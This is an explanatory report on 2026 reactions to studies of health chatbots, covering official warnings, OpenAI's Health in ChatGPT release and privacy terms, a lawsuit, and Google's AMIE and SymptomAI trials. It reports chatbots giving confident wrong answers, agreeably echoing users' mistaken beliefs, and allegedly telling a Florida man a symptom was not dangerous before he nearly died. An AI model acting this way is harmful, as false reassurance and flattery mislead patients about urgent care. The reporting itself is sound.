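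The letters also don't show what a patient would have done. One of ChatGPT Health's replies to the diabetes patient, which the researchers scored as C, included advice to seek emergency care sooner if persistent vomiting developed. A patient who followed that advice might reach hospital in time, while another might read "24–48 hours" and wait. John Mafi, a primary care doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told NBC News that a product like this needs a controlled trial before release to make sure the benefits outweigh the harms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues proposed a cheaper first step, in which researchers script the patient's answers in advance so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. They called it the most important experiment missing from the field, including their own work.

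## What the chief medical officer, doctors and health bodies told the public

Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that GPs increasingly have to start consultations by "undoing" incorrect information that patients got from AI. Pulse mentioned this recent warning in *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, an article for GPs about the Mount Sinai test. Other doctors, a patient safety organisation and the UK's medicines regulator gave similar warnings, some before the Oxford paper came out.

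### What Whitty said, and when

At a Medical Journalists' Association event, Whitty was asked about people using LLMs such as ChatGPT to explain their symptoms. According to Pulse's *GPs forced to ‘undo’ incorrect AI information patients read*, he answered that the models are "not good enough" for quite a large number of the problems people have. He was particularly concerned about patients who have several conditions or a rare disease, or who come from an ethnic group with a different pattern of disease.

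His main complaint was that most LLMs are "remarkably bad at saying 'I don't know'", or at telling someone that an answer has only a 10% chance of being right. He called them "often both confident and wrong", and said a GP then has very little time to correct what the patient has read. He said that government and the medical profession tell the public how uncertain their information is. He expected the models to "get a lot better", but said that for now "we don't know which" answers are accurate.

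Whitty probably spoke in March 2026 or the last days of February, a few weeks after the Oxford paper came out, but published accounts don't give the exact day. Pulse wrote that Whitty had spoken "last week" and mentioned a recent analysis by the Health Foundation, a health charity. DJS Research's *UK adults back new NHS app features but remain cautious on AI* (2026) dates that analysis to March 2026, and Payne called Whitty's warning recent in her article of 31 March.

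Pulse reported his remarks as an answer to a general question and did not mention the study, so the timing alone doesn't show that he was responding to it. In the article that Gavi republished, Payne opened with his warning and then turned to her own results, without claiming that one had prompted the other.

Whitty had also stressed uncertainty before the paper appeared. HIFA's *Why health misinformation spreads* (2025) has extracts from a BMJ report on one of his lectures, published the previous November. In the lecture, he said health had kept improving for 160 years despite extensive misinformation. By the journal's summary, his answer to misinformation was to talk honestly about uncertainty.

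### How well the evidence supports him

Pulse's account gives no figures to support the remarks, but other research is relevant. In the Mount Sinai test, the researchers required ChatGPT Health to state its confidence as a percentage, and it was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. This supports Whitty's complaint that the models are confident and wrong, but it also shows a problem with asking them for percentages, because the ones ChatGPT Health gave were almost useless. A stated confidence of 80% helps a patient only if about 80% of such answers are right.

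Researchers quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) made a related criticism in April, writing that clinicians keep several possible diagnoses open and refine them, whereas LLMs "collapse prematurely into single answers". Nadkarni, the senior author of the Mount Sinai test, was not involved in that work. He told the newspaper that chatbots mostly match patterns, and that this works poorly when information is scarce.

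The article also covered a BMJ Open study of five popular chatbots. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, half of the chatbots' answers had significant faults. Nicholas Tiller, who led the study, told the BBC that chatbots are "designed to give very confident, very authoritative responses". *Should you really trust health advice from an AI chatbot?* (Awuah, 2026), a republication of the BBC's feature, describes how Tiller's team phrased questions to invite misinformation, for instance by asking which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer. One chatbot suggested naturopathy when it should have answered that none can. The figure of one half is therefore not the error rate for ordinary questions, though worried patients do sometimes ask leading ones.

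There is less evidence about the patients Whitty singled out. Payne describes the Oxford scenarios as common medical situations, so the study is little help on rare diseases. The Mount Sinai researchers changed the patient's race in otherwise identical cases and found no significant difference in how the model treated them. But Whitty was talking about groups whose pattern of disease differs, which would take different cases to test.

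The evidence that GPs have to undo AI errors comes from doctors' own experience. Knut Schroeder, a Bristol GP, described spending "valuable time untangling AI errors and rebuilding patient trust" in Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* (November 2026). He said some patients delay seeking care for serious symptoms, while others arrive overly anxious after a wrong self-diagnosis. Neither he nor Whitty said how many such consultations there were. Physicians in TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) named social media, not patients' use of chatbots, as the biggest contributor to the rise in medical misinformation.

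GPs also see only some of the people who ask a chatbot. The BBC interviewed Abi, a woman from Manchester with health anxiety, who asked ChatGPT about a suspected urinary infection. It sent her to a pharmacist, who prescribed an antibiotic, so she did not need a GP. In January she hurt her back in a fall while hiking, and ChatGPT told her that she had punctured an organ and should go to A&E. She waited three hours, felt the pain ease and went home. A GP would not have heard about either conversation. Some patients who do see a GP may not mention the chatbot. Digital Health reported that 38% of those in the Semble survey were uncomfortable telling their healthcare provider about information they had found online.

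### False certainty and failed communication

Whitty criticised the answers that chatbots give. The Oxford researchers put more emphasis on the conversations that produce those answers and on what people do with them. Payne called the problem "a failure of communication between human and machine".

The Oxford conversations only partly match Whitty's description. The chatbots often suggested more than one possible condition rather than giving a single confident answer. GPT-4o suggested only that the "terrible headache" might be a migraine or a tension headache, and dangerously failed to mention a brain haemorrhage. Expressing more doubt, as Whitty asked, would not necessarily prevent such an omission.

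His suggestion would have helped some participants, though. Many had seen the right condition in a list but picked another, and a rough probability beside each condition would have given them a basis for choosing. It would have done little for someone who left out an important symptom, unless the chatbot had also explained what further information would make its answer more certain.

Margaret McCartney, a GP in Glasgow, gave the BBC another reason why people trust the answers. A web search leads to a site with many signs of whether it is reliable, while a chatbot seems to give supportive advice made for the person asking. She thought this probably changes how people interpret the advice. In the same feature, Mahdi said that study participants who searched the web mostly ended up on the NHS website and "were better prepared". That may be why the control group named the condition more often,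 although they were no better at deciding where to seek care.

### What the medical journals made of it

Helen Salisbury's BMJ column was one of the few responses to discuss the study in detail. The column is dated 15 May 2026 on BMJ Future Health, a sister site, but so are many other articles there, so it probably appeared earlier in the spring.

Salisbury argued that reaching a diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job, and perhaps the smaller part. Patients bring some symptoms that point to several illnesses and others that fit none, so the doctor has to decide what to investigate and when it is safe to leave a symptom unexplained. An exam question with one right answer can't test this. Salisbury's argument is close to Whitty's point about uncertainty.

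She called the 43% rate of correct advice on what to do next "alarmingly low". She didn't mention in her column that people using their ordinary sources did no better, so her alarm should extend to web searches. She also wrote that the chatbots tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were. Payne and colleagues found that tendency in the participants' answers, whether or not they had used a chatbot.

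Salisbury ended by objecting to the researchers' question for future work about why humans fail when they interact with these tools. "Is it really the humans who are failing?" she asked. Bean would probably agree, since he too put the responsibility on the chatbot.

An editorial in eClinicalMedicine, a Lancet journal, went further and called for coordinated global action. It argued that health authorities urgently need to warn people through publicity campaigns and disclaimers while the world waits for regulation and safer tools. HIFA's *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) reprints extracts from the editorial, which rely mainly on the Mount Sinai test and its 52% figure. The editorial includes diabetic ketoacidosis among the emergencies that ChatGPT Health "often misclassified", which overstates the result, since most of the errors involved asthma.

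### ECRI's ranking

On 21 January 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health and almost three weeks before the Oxford paper came out, the American patient safety organisation ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among the year's health technology hazards (Healthcare Innovation, *Chatbot Misuse Tops ECRI’s Health Technology Hazard List*, 2026). A sudden loss of access to electronic systems and patient information came second, and substandard and falsified medical products came third.

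In *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, ECRI gave reasons similar to Whitty's. It said that companies program chatbots to sound confident and always provide an answer, even when the answer isn't reliable. It also said that chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts.

In its most detailed example, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade. This pad carries current safely out of the body during surgery with an electrical instrument. The chatbot approved the placement, which could burn a patient. A nurse or surgeon might ask that question, but a patient at home would have little reason to. ECRI's warning covers clinicians' use of chatbots as well as the public's.

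The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI picks the hazards it considers most urgent, which are not necessarily those that cause the most frequent or severe incidents. The centre, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, adds that ECRI tested general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and deliberately left out health products such as ChatGPT Health. The ranking is a judgement about a growing risk from general chatbots, so it is a stretch to cite it against ChatGPT Health.

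ECRI advised people to learn the tools' limits and check a chatbot's answers with a knowledgeable source. It told health systems to train their clinicians and to audit AI tools regularly.

### "Not a replacement for a professional"

In November 2025, Ed Middleton, director of strategy at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), responded to the Semble survey by saying that chatbots "can be helpful for general information" but should not replace advice from a healthcare professional. The MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK.

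The Academy of Medical Sciences, which represents leading British medical researchers, also commented on AI around the time OpenAI released its health features to Americans in July 2026. In its *Can you spot health misinformation*, Yvonne Doyle, a former medical director of Public Health England, said AI could direct people to trusted sources if they used it well, but warned that it can "mislead more convincingly than earlier forms of misinformation" and exploit uncertainty. The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors* presented this as a warning about chatbots and reported it alongside the American release. The Academy's campaign covered health misinformation in general, and people in its poll named vaccines, diet and cancer as the subjects most affected.

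In the poll, 69% of adults said the public finds it difficult to spot misleading health information, but only 28% said they found it difficult themselves. This could make a publicity campaign less effective, because people may not act on a warning they think is meant for others.

On 1 October, Whitty and Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, published *Meeting the challenge of health misinformation together* on the Academy's website (McLean and Whitty, 2026). They were a little more positive than he had been in the spring. They thought AI tools could help people understand straightforward health concerns and find ways to look after themselves, but said that AI-generated information can't replace professional judgement and that tools for the public need rigorous evaluation. They also addressed his earlier complaint about certainty by recommending that the tools state how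 certain they are, ideally as a number, so that others can assess them. Researchers could then compare the stated numbers with the results, as the Mount Sinai team did.

McLean and Whitty warned against treating misinformation as a "lazy diagnosis" for every problem in healthcare, because people also make choices for practical reasons, including difficulty getting care. Even OpenAI told the BBC that ChatGPT should not replace a professional, but someone who can't get an appointment for 12 days learns little from hearing this standard advice again. Rachel Power, chief executive of the Patients Association, told Digital Health that people use AI because they want prompt answers while the health service is overstretched. She thought the NHS should adapt to this.

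### Helping people use chatbots more safely

Eleven days after the Oxford paper was published, NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots* (2026) announced a University of Birmingham project to write The Health Chatbot Users' Guide. Joseph Alderman, who leads the project, said that ignoring the use of chatbots "leaves the public to navigate a hazardous information landscape unaided".

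The team calls its approach harm reduction, a term from drug policy, where needle exchanges make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. The risks it lists are plausible but wrong medical guidance, social bias, loss of privacy and what it calls an echo chamber, in which a chatbot built to be agreeable repeats a user's mistaken belief instead of challenging it. Three members of the public are co-investigators, and a public steering group helps set the direction. In February the guide did not yet exist, and the team was still inviting people to help shape it.

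Researchers could run a trial like Oxford's to test whether such a guide would work, giving every participant a chatbot but only half of them the guide, then comparing their answers. The trial would be useful because the Oxford results give reasons for both hope and doubt. A guide could teach people to ask a chatbot which of its suggestions is the most dangerous, but it can't cover every symptom that matters.

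Flashman argues that the public needs to be taught to use chatbots and cites the Oxford study as a reason, but he acknowledges that the NHS has no obvious mandate to train people to use commercial products. He also raises privacy concerns. By May 2016 up to 1.5 million people had registered to opt out of Care.data, an NHS programme to join up patient records, and NHS England closed it that July. Flashman writes that many of the same patients now paste test results and medication lists into chatbots that operate outside the NHS's safeguards.

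### A GP in your pocket

The government wants the NHS App to include an AI "GP in your pocket" by 2028 that can handle enquiries about non-urgent care. Policy Connect, a British think tank, says the average wait for a non-urgent GP appointment is one to three weeks, so it sees the tool as a chance to draw people away from unregulated chatbots.

Patients were divided in a Health Foundation poll of 8,000 adults, carried out between July and October 2025, before the Oxford paper appeared. Pulse's *NHS App ‘GP in your pocket’ function could face patient resistance* reports that 49% would use the feature for non-urgent care and 32% would not. Support was weaker in households where the main earner was unemployed or in casual work, with 35% for and 36% against, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*.

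People using a service for "non-urgent" problems must first decide whether a symptom such as a headache can wait, and most participants in the Oxford study got decisions of that kind wrong. A safe version of the feature would therefore have to recognise emergencies among users who wrongly think their symptoms can wait. Payne and colleagues called claims that LLMs are ready for this role "premature" and warned that a careless rollout could reinforce people's tendency to underestimate symptoms.

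The NHS has an advantage over the chatbots the Oxford participants used, because it can decide which questions its feature must ask and test the feature on patients before releasing it. The fair comparison would be between the feature and what those patients use now, which for many is a search engine or ChatGPT.

### Who cited the study, and whether any rule changed

Few of these responses rest on the Oxford study:

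| Response | Date | Cites the Oxford study? |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA's advice | November 2025 | No, it came before the paper |
| ECRI's ranking | January 2026 | No, it came before the paper |
| Birmingham's announcement of its guide | February 2026 | No |
| Whitty's remarks to journalists | About March 2026 | Not in Pulse's account |
| eClinicalMedicine editorial | March 2026 | Not in the extracts from HIFA |
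| AAFP commentary | March 2026 | Yes |
| Salisbury's column | By May 2026 | Yes |
| Academy of Medical Sciences' campaign | About July 2026 | No |
| Flashman's article | November 2026 | Yes |

The Patient Information Forum, a British membership body for people who produce health information, also shared the study with its members in *AI risks for people seeking medical advice* (2026). Doctors and patient groups referred to the study more than officials did.

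No regulator is known to have changed a rule because of the Oxford study. The nearest thing to a change in Britain is the work of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, but that work began earlier. The commission was announced on 26 September 2025 and is an independent group that advises the MHRA and has no statutory powers, according to its *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings*.

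The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It argued that current regulation suits products that stay much the same, whereas AI products change quickly and perform differently in different settings, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Oxford researchers faced this difficulty when OpenAI replaced the model they had tested. The commission also proposed authorising new AI in stages, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates on learner drivers' cars.

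The government's press release, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), uses tools that detect strokes and skin cancers and software that saves clinicians time as its examples of AI in the NHS. Hospitals and surgeries choose these products. It is harder to apply the same rules to a chatbot that people use at home and whose maker says it is not for diagnosis. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) did not itself change the law, and the government said its response would follow separately.

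On 2 November, 115 British health charities and other organisations, including Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation, published an open letter to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. The letter, organised by the Patient Information Forum, urged him to bring companies, regulators and patient groups together to agree minimum safety standards for chatbots. The organisations also want AI systems in the UK to give priority to verified NHS and British sources, and to direct people to proper help on high-risk subjects. Sophie Randall, the forum's director, complained that chatbots often give British patients American information, a problem that better sources would address. Better sources might do less for the problems in the Oxford transcripts, where Command R+ mistook gallstones for indigestion even though it could search the web.

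## The release of Health in ChatGPT to US adults in July 2026

On 23 July 2026, OpenAI began letting American adults, including those on the free plan, connect their medical records to ChatGPT without joining a waitlist. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature for logged-in users aged 18 and over, on the web and on Apple's mobile devices.

Users can connect Apple Health, records from many US hospitals, the clinic operator One Medical, and the lab-testing company Function Health. The hospital records come through software made by Epic and Oracle Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Fitness apps such as MyFitnessPal, which connected directly in January, can now share data with ChatGPT only through Apple Health.

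Users can ask ChatGPT health questions without connecting any data. People outside the United States, including the British public from whom the Oxford team recruited, can't connect medical records.

### From 230 million to 300 million

In July OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, about 30% more than the 230 million a week it reported in January. OpenAI said in January that it had analysed conversations, but it gave no method for the new figure. It also changed the category from "health and wellness" to "health-related questions". The two categories probably overlap heavily, since the July examples still include building a healthier routine, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it counted them in the same way.

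Even if it did, the rise doesn't show that people rely on ChatGPT more for their health. ChatGPT may simply have gained users, and the announcement doesn't give the total number of users needed to check this.

Some outlets misreported the number, as they had in January. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) reported 300 million questions instead of 300 million people.

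### Why OpenAI dropped the separate space

In January, OpenAI had set up a separate space in ChatGPT for health conversations. According to its written announcement, more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside that space. Fierce Healthcare reported that a member of OpenAI's health team gave the figure at the press briefing as more than 70% of users. The two measures differ because a few users could account for most of the conversations.

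OpenAI's example of a health question that comes up elsewhere is one from someone planning meals around a food allergy. If the 70% includes many conversations like that, it is weak evidence of where people asked about worrying symptoms.

With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation. Users can still manage accounts and view records in a Health tab, and typing "@Health" in a message tells ChatGPT to use the data. This makes a person's medical history available where they are more likely to ask questions, but it also removes a barrier that OpenAI had promoted as a privacy protection six months earlier. Chats from the first version stay in a separate project with the old restrictions.

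### Permissions, training and what remains

At launch, ChatGPT asked before using connected data, and users could agree once or permanently. OpenAI changed this default in September. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, Health now follows a user's general setting for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services. The default setting is "Allow low-risk actions". "Allow read actions" is a stricter option, so the default presumably lets ChatGPT read a user's records without asking each time. Users can switch to "Always ask".

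OpenAI has also weakened its promise about training. In July it said it would not use connected data, or conversations that drew on it, to train its foundation models or target advertising, whatever the user's settings. That promise was still on its help page in early November. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, applies the promise only to the connected data. Conversations that refer to the data "may be used to improve our models depending on your ChatGPT settings".

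OpenAI therefore won't train on the blood test in a user's records, but it may train on the chat in which ChatGPT explains that blood test. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". In July, OpenAI's promise on advertising covered both synced data and conversations. In the notice, OpenAI repeats the promise only for synced data, though this doesn't show that it uses the conversations for advertising.

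| | At launch, 23 July | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Web, iPhone and iPad | Also Android and the desktop app |
| Default before using connected data | Ask the user | "Allow low-risk actions" |
| Training on synced data | No | No |
| Training on conversations that use it | No | Depends on the user's settings |
| Synced data after disconnecting | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days | The same |
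| Health details in old chats | Stay until the user deletes the chats | The same |

Disconnecting an account doesn't erase everything ChatGPT has learned from it. OpenAI's 30-day promise covers only the synced data. An answer about a diagnosis, for example, stays in the chat history, and ChatGPT can also form memories from health conversations, though not directly from the records. A user who wants to remove everything would also need to delete the chats and check the memories.

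As with the January version, HIPAA offers users little protection. Before the release, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School warned in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* that people who upload their full records risk privacy violations, poor advice and even discrimination. But OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that the data may fall under the consumer health privacy laws of Washington and Nevada. It says it doesn't sell personal data but may disclose it to contractors or to meet a legal obligation.

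### What the changes could do for the Oxford failures

Connected records could help where a participant left out their medical history. In one conversation in the Oxford study, a chatbot gave a tired, breathless new mother a list of possible causes, with anaemia in the middle. A record of the birth and a recent low blood count would have given it good reason to put anaemia first. That would also have helped with the participants' other difficulty, choosing from a list.

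But she would have needed a recent blood test, and records don't include a symptom that has only just started. OpenAI also warns that records may be incomplete and may list medicines the patient has stopped taking. Even up-to-date results don't guarantee good advice. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health underestimated the diabetic emergency only when it had the patient's blood results.

OpenAI also improved the models. It repeated that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, had become better at spotting urgent cases and asking for context. It called GPT-5.6 Sol, which is for paying users, its strongest model yet for health.

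Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president for health products, told reporters that the latest GPT-5 models recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. How reassuring those figures are depends on which emergencies OpenAI used. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health got all the textbook emergencies right, but only about half of its responses on asthma and diabetes were correct.

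A small error rate also matters more with 300 million weekly users. If one in a thousand of them, or 300,000 people, had an emergency and ChatGPT missed 1% of those cases, it would miss 3,000 people a week. The one in a thousand is an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't published the real proportion. Her figures also cover only the advice, not what people do with it.

Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician who helps lead OpenAI's physician network, told the same briefing that the company has to test situations that are "ambiguous, messy, noisy and underspecified". In February, Mahdi had criticised exam-style benchmarks for leaving out such situations. OpenAI says physicians tested the product extensively with connected data before release. It did not announce a trial in which members of the public used the product and researchers checked what they decided to do.

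### The lawsuit

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco the day before the release. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reported his allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him. No court is known to have ruled on the case.

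Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes how Winters, who had long-standing bowel and prostate problems, started using GPT-4o in June 2024. At first he asked general questions, and ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider. The complaint alleges that these reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer. He uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and advised him to rest in a recliner and limit his movement.

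On 13 July 2025 he collapsed with clots in both lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots. Hours earlier he had asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin. It allegedly replied that this was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic trouble, and "not something dangerous".

If the complaint is accurate, this failure was quite unlike most of those in the Oxford transcripts. The Oxford participants told the chatbots too little and often ignored the answers, whereas Winters told ChatGPT a great deal and followed its advice for weeks. His medical history may even have made the last answer worse by giving the chatbot an easy explanation for a new symptom. Doctors can make the same mistake with patients they know well. This is a reason to test how Health in ChatGPT handles new problems in people with long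 records, as well as whether it can find the relevant result.

The case is weaker evidence about the product OpenAI released in July. Winters used GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford study, six months before ChatGPT Health existed. His lawyers connect his case to ChatGPT Health by citing early research that they say found ChatGPT products "routinely miss high-risk medical emergencies". The Mount Sinai results don't support a claim that strong. The lawyers also write that hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT about health every day, but OpenAI's figure is per week.

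Quartz (2026) counted eight legal claims, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws. Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. He is seeking damages and a court order to stop ChatGPT Health from operating until independent evaluators find it safe. Such an order would affect far more people than any of the official warnings have.

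OpenAI told CBS News that its chatbot isn't meant to replace medical professionals. Asked about the case at the briefing, Alexander said that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" is too simple, and that many people can't get good care in time. She is right that other things shape such decisions, as Winters had spent years seeing doctors who, he says, largely dismissed his symptoms. But she didn't address whether ChatGPT gave the advice he alleges.

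In an earlier lawsuit, a family blamed an overdose on ChatGPT's advice about drugs. OpenAI said the conversations took place on a version that was no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. It had said much the same about the Oxford study. A model's retirement is relevant to how safe ChatGPT is today, but it does little to answer a claim that the old model injured someone.

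### How the press received the release

Privacy got more attention than the quality of the advice. The News International's *Is sharing health data with ChatGPT worth the risk?* (2026) described the feature as an exchange in which people give sensitive information to another company. CBS News put a similar question to health and AI experts in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, described the release as a test of whether consumers would trust AI with their records. In EMARKETER's January survey, 84% of Americans who used AI for health information used ChatGPT, and 49% used Google's Gemini.

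News coverage of the release mostly mentioned the research as background. Fierce Healthcare gave one sentence to warnings in Nature Medicine and BMJ studies about inaccurate or even dangerous advice. It didn't specify which of the two Nature Medicine studies published by then it meant. The same article gave much more space to the lawsuit, which involved a named man and a near-fatal illness.

News reports in July described the terms in force that month, which may have changed since. People who connected their records after reading that OpenAI would never train on the resulting conversations may want to check their settings again.

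### Where things stood in early December

Health in ChatGPT was still available only in the United States. On 19 November, OpenAI announced that it would extend Health to Android and the desktop app, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*. Schwartz (2026) reported its arrival on Android five days later in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*. Android users connect their data through Health Connect, Google's counterpart to Apple Health. OpenAI's help page no longer gives 18 as the minimum age and explains how parents can turn Health off for a teenager's account, which suggests that some teenagers can now use it.

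ChatGPT can also start a conversation by alerting users when new records arrive or when it detects a trend in their data. Since 28 September, users have been able to select a test result and get an explanation without having to work out how to word a question, though they still have to describe a new pain themselves.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that GPT-6 models began replacing the earlier ones in ordinary chats on 7 October, first for paying users and then for everyone else. Alexander's 99% figures were for GPT-5 models, so OpenAI's safety evidence from the launch now comes from older models, which is the weakness OpenAI found in the Oxford study.

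OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated the 300 million figure since July. It also doesn't seem to have said how many people have connected their records, so nobody outside the company knows how many of those conversations draw on more than what the user types.

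## Studies of newer chatbots, March to November 2026

In two studies from 2026, people asked a chatbot about their own symptoms, which nobody in the Oxford trial did. Google ran both, using chatbots it had set up to interview patients. Other researchers tested models from several companies on written cases or lists of questions, so their results show what chatbots advise but not what people do with the advice.

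### Patients at a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), Google's experimental chatbot for medical consultations. Patients at a primary care practice in Boston exchanged text messages with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients finished a conversation, and 98 of them then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner as planned. The researchers posted a preprint in March 2026, and The Lancet published the study in October.

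AMIE runs on Gemini 2.5, Google's general-purpose model, without extra medical training. It asks what the problem is, then chooses further questions based on the illnesses it is considering and the information it still needs. It summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections, then lists possible diagnoses as topics to raise with the doctor. The chatbots in the Oxford study usually listed diagnoses without taking these steps first. After the first 50 patients, AMIE's replies became slow and the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results come from both models.

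Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then checked whether AMIE had listed it, or something very close to it. AMIE's first suggestion matched in 55 of 98 cases (56%). One of its first three matched in 73 cases (about 75%), and one of its first seven in 88 (90%).

The paper's abstract leads with the 90% figure for seven suggestions, but a list that long is more useful to a doctor than to a patient at home, who would have to choose from it. The figure for three suggestions is easier to compare with the Oxford study, where chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average and mentioned a relevant one in 65% to 73% of conversations. The two studies differed in their patients, illnesses and scoring, so the similarity in results may be a coincidence. Brodeur and colleagues did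 not measure what the patients concluded.

In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. The researchers had sent AMIE's list to the clinician before the appointment. If the list influenced the diagnosis, AMIE was partly being scored against its own suggestions. Its accuracy was high in both groups but tended to be higher in these cases than in the 46 that a test confirmed. The list's influence could explain the difference, but illnesses that need no test may also be easier to recognise.

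The researchers also asked other physicians to compare AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', without telling them which were which. The physicians saw no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. This doesn't establish that AMIE is as good as a doctor, because the sample was small and the clinicians had more information. They could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat.

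AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation but did not predict whether AMIE was right. Whitty's complaint about chatbots that are "both confident and wrong" therefore applies even to one that takes a careful medical history.

### The safety record

A physician watched every conversation over a video call, with instructions to stop it if the patient asked, or if the physician saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, marked distress about the chatbot, or a potential for clinical harm. No physician had to stop any of the 100 conversations. That makes frequent serious problems unlikely, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out uncommon ones. Even if 3% of conversations needed stopping, a sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of including none.

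The preprint describes three cases in which physicians stepped in to correct AMIE or add something. In one, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the physician explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming.

Reports of the journal version give higher numbers. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE hallucinated in one conversation and physicians added clinical information in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six conversations. One doctor rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious.

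The study provides little evidence about triage. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. AMIE sent nobody to hospital, and its ability to recognise a real emergency remains untested. Participants had also already decided to see a doctor, so the study could not test that decision.

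All the patients came from one clinic, and they needed a laptop or desktop computer to take part. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can say whether patients would have done just as well without AMIE. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and many of the authors work for Google. The researchers wrote that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study could not show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision.

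Schaekermann (2026) announced the publication for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The preprint's evidence on relationships comes from surveys and interviews. Clinicians returned surveys for 44 cases in which they had read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. They found it helpful in 75% of those cases and thought it might have changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, they compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said patients arrived with their thoughts in order. This use of AMIE is close to the secretarial role Payne proposed for chatbots.

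### Symptoms reported through Fitbit

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea without a supervising doctor. They recruited Americans through a notification in the app for Google's Fitbit fitness trackers between June 2025 and April 2026. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation about their symptoms. Participants were unpaid and were told in the consent form that the study did not provide medical care. Just over two thirds were women, and more than half were aged 30 to 49.

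The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. The basic version, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, imitated an ordinary chatbot and let people decide what to tell it. Two versions asked the standard questions doctors learn in training, such as when a symptom began, where it is and what makes it worse. One asked a fixed set, and the other could skip questions that didn't apply. The last two versions chose their own questions. One updated its list of possible diagnoses with every message, and the other held the list back until the end.

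All four interviewing versions beat the basic one, by 27.57% on average. The two with standard questions included the right diagnosis among five suggestions 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the strongest evidence so far that the Oxford chatbots did badly partly because they asked so few questions. The participants had real symptoms and were randomly assigned to be interviewed or not.

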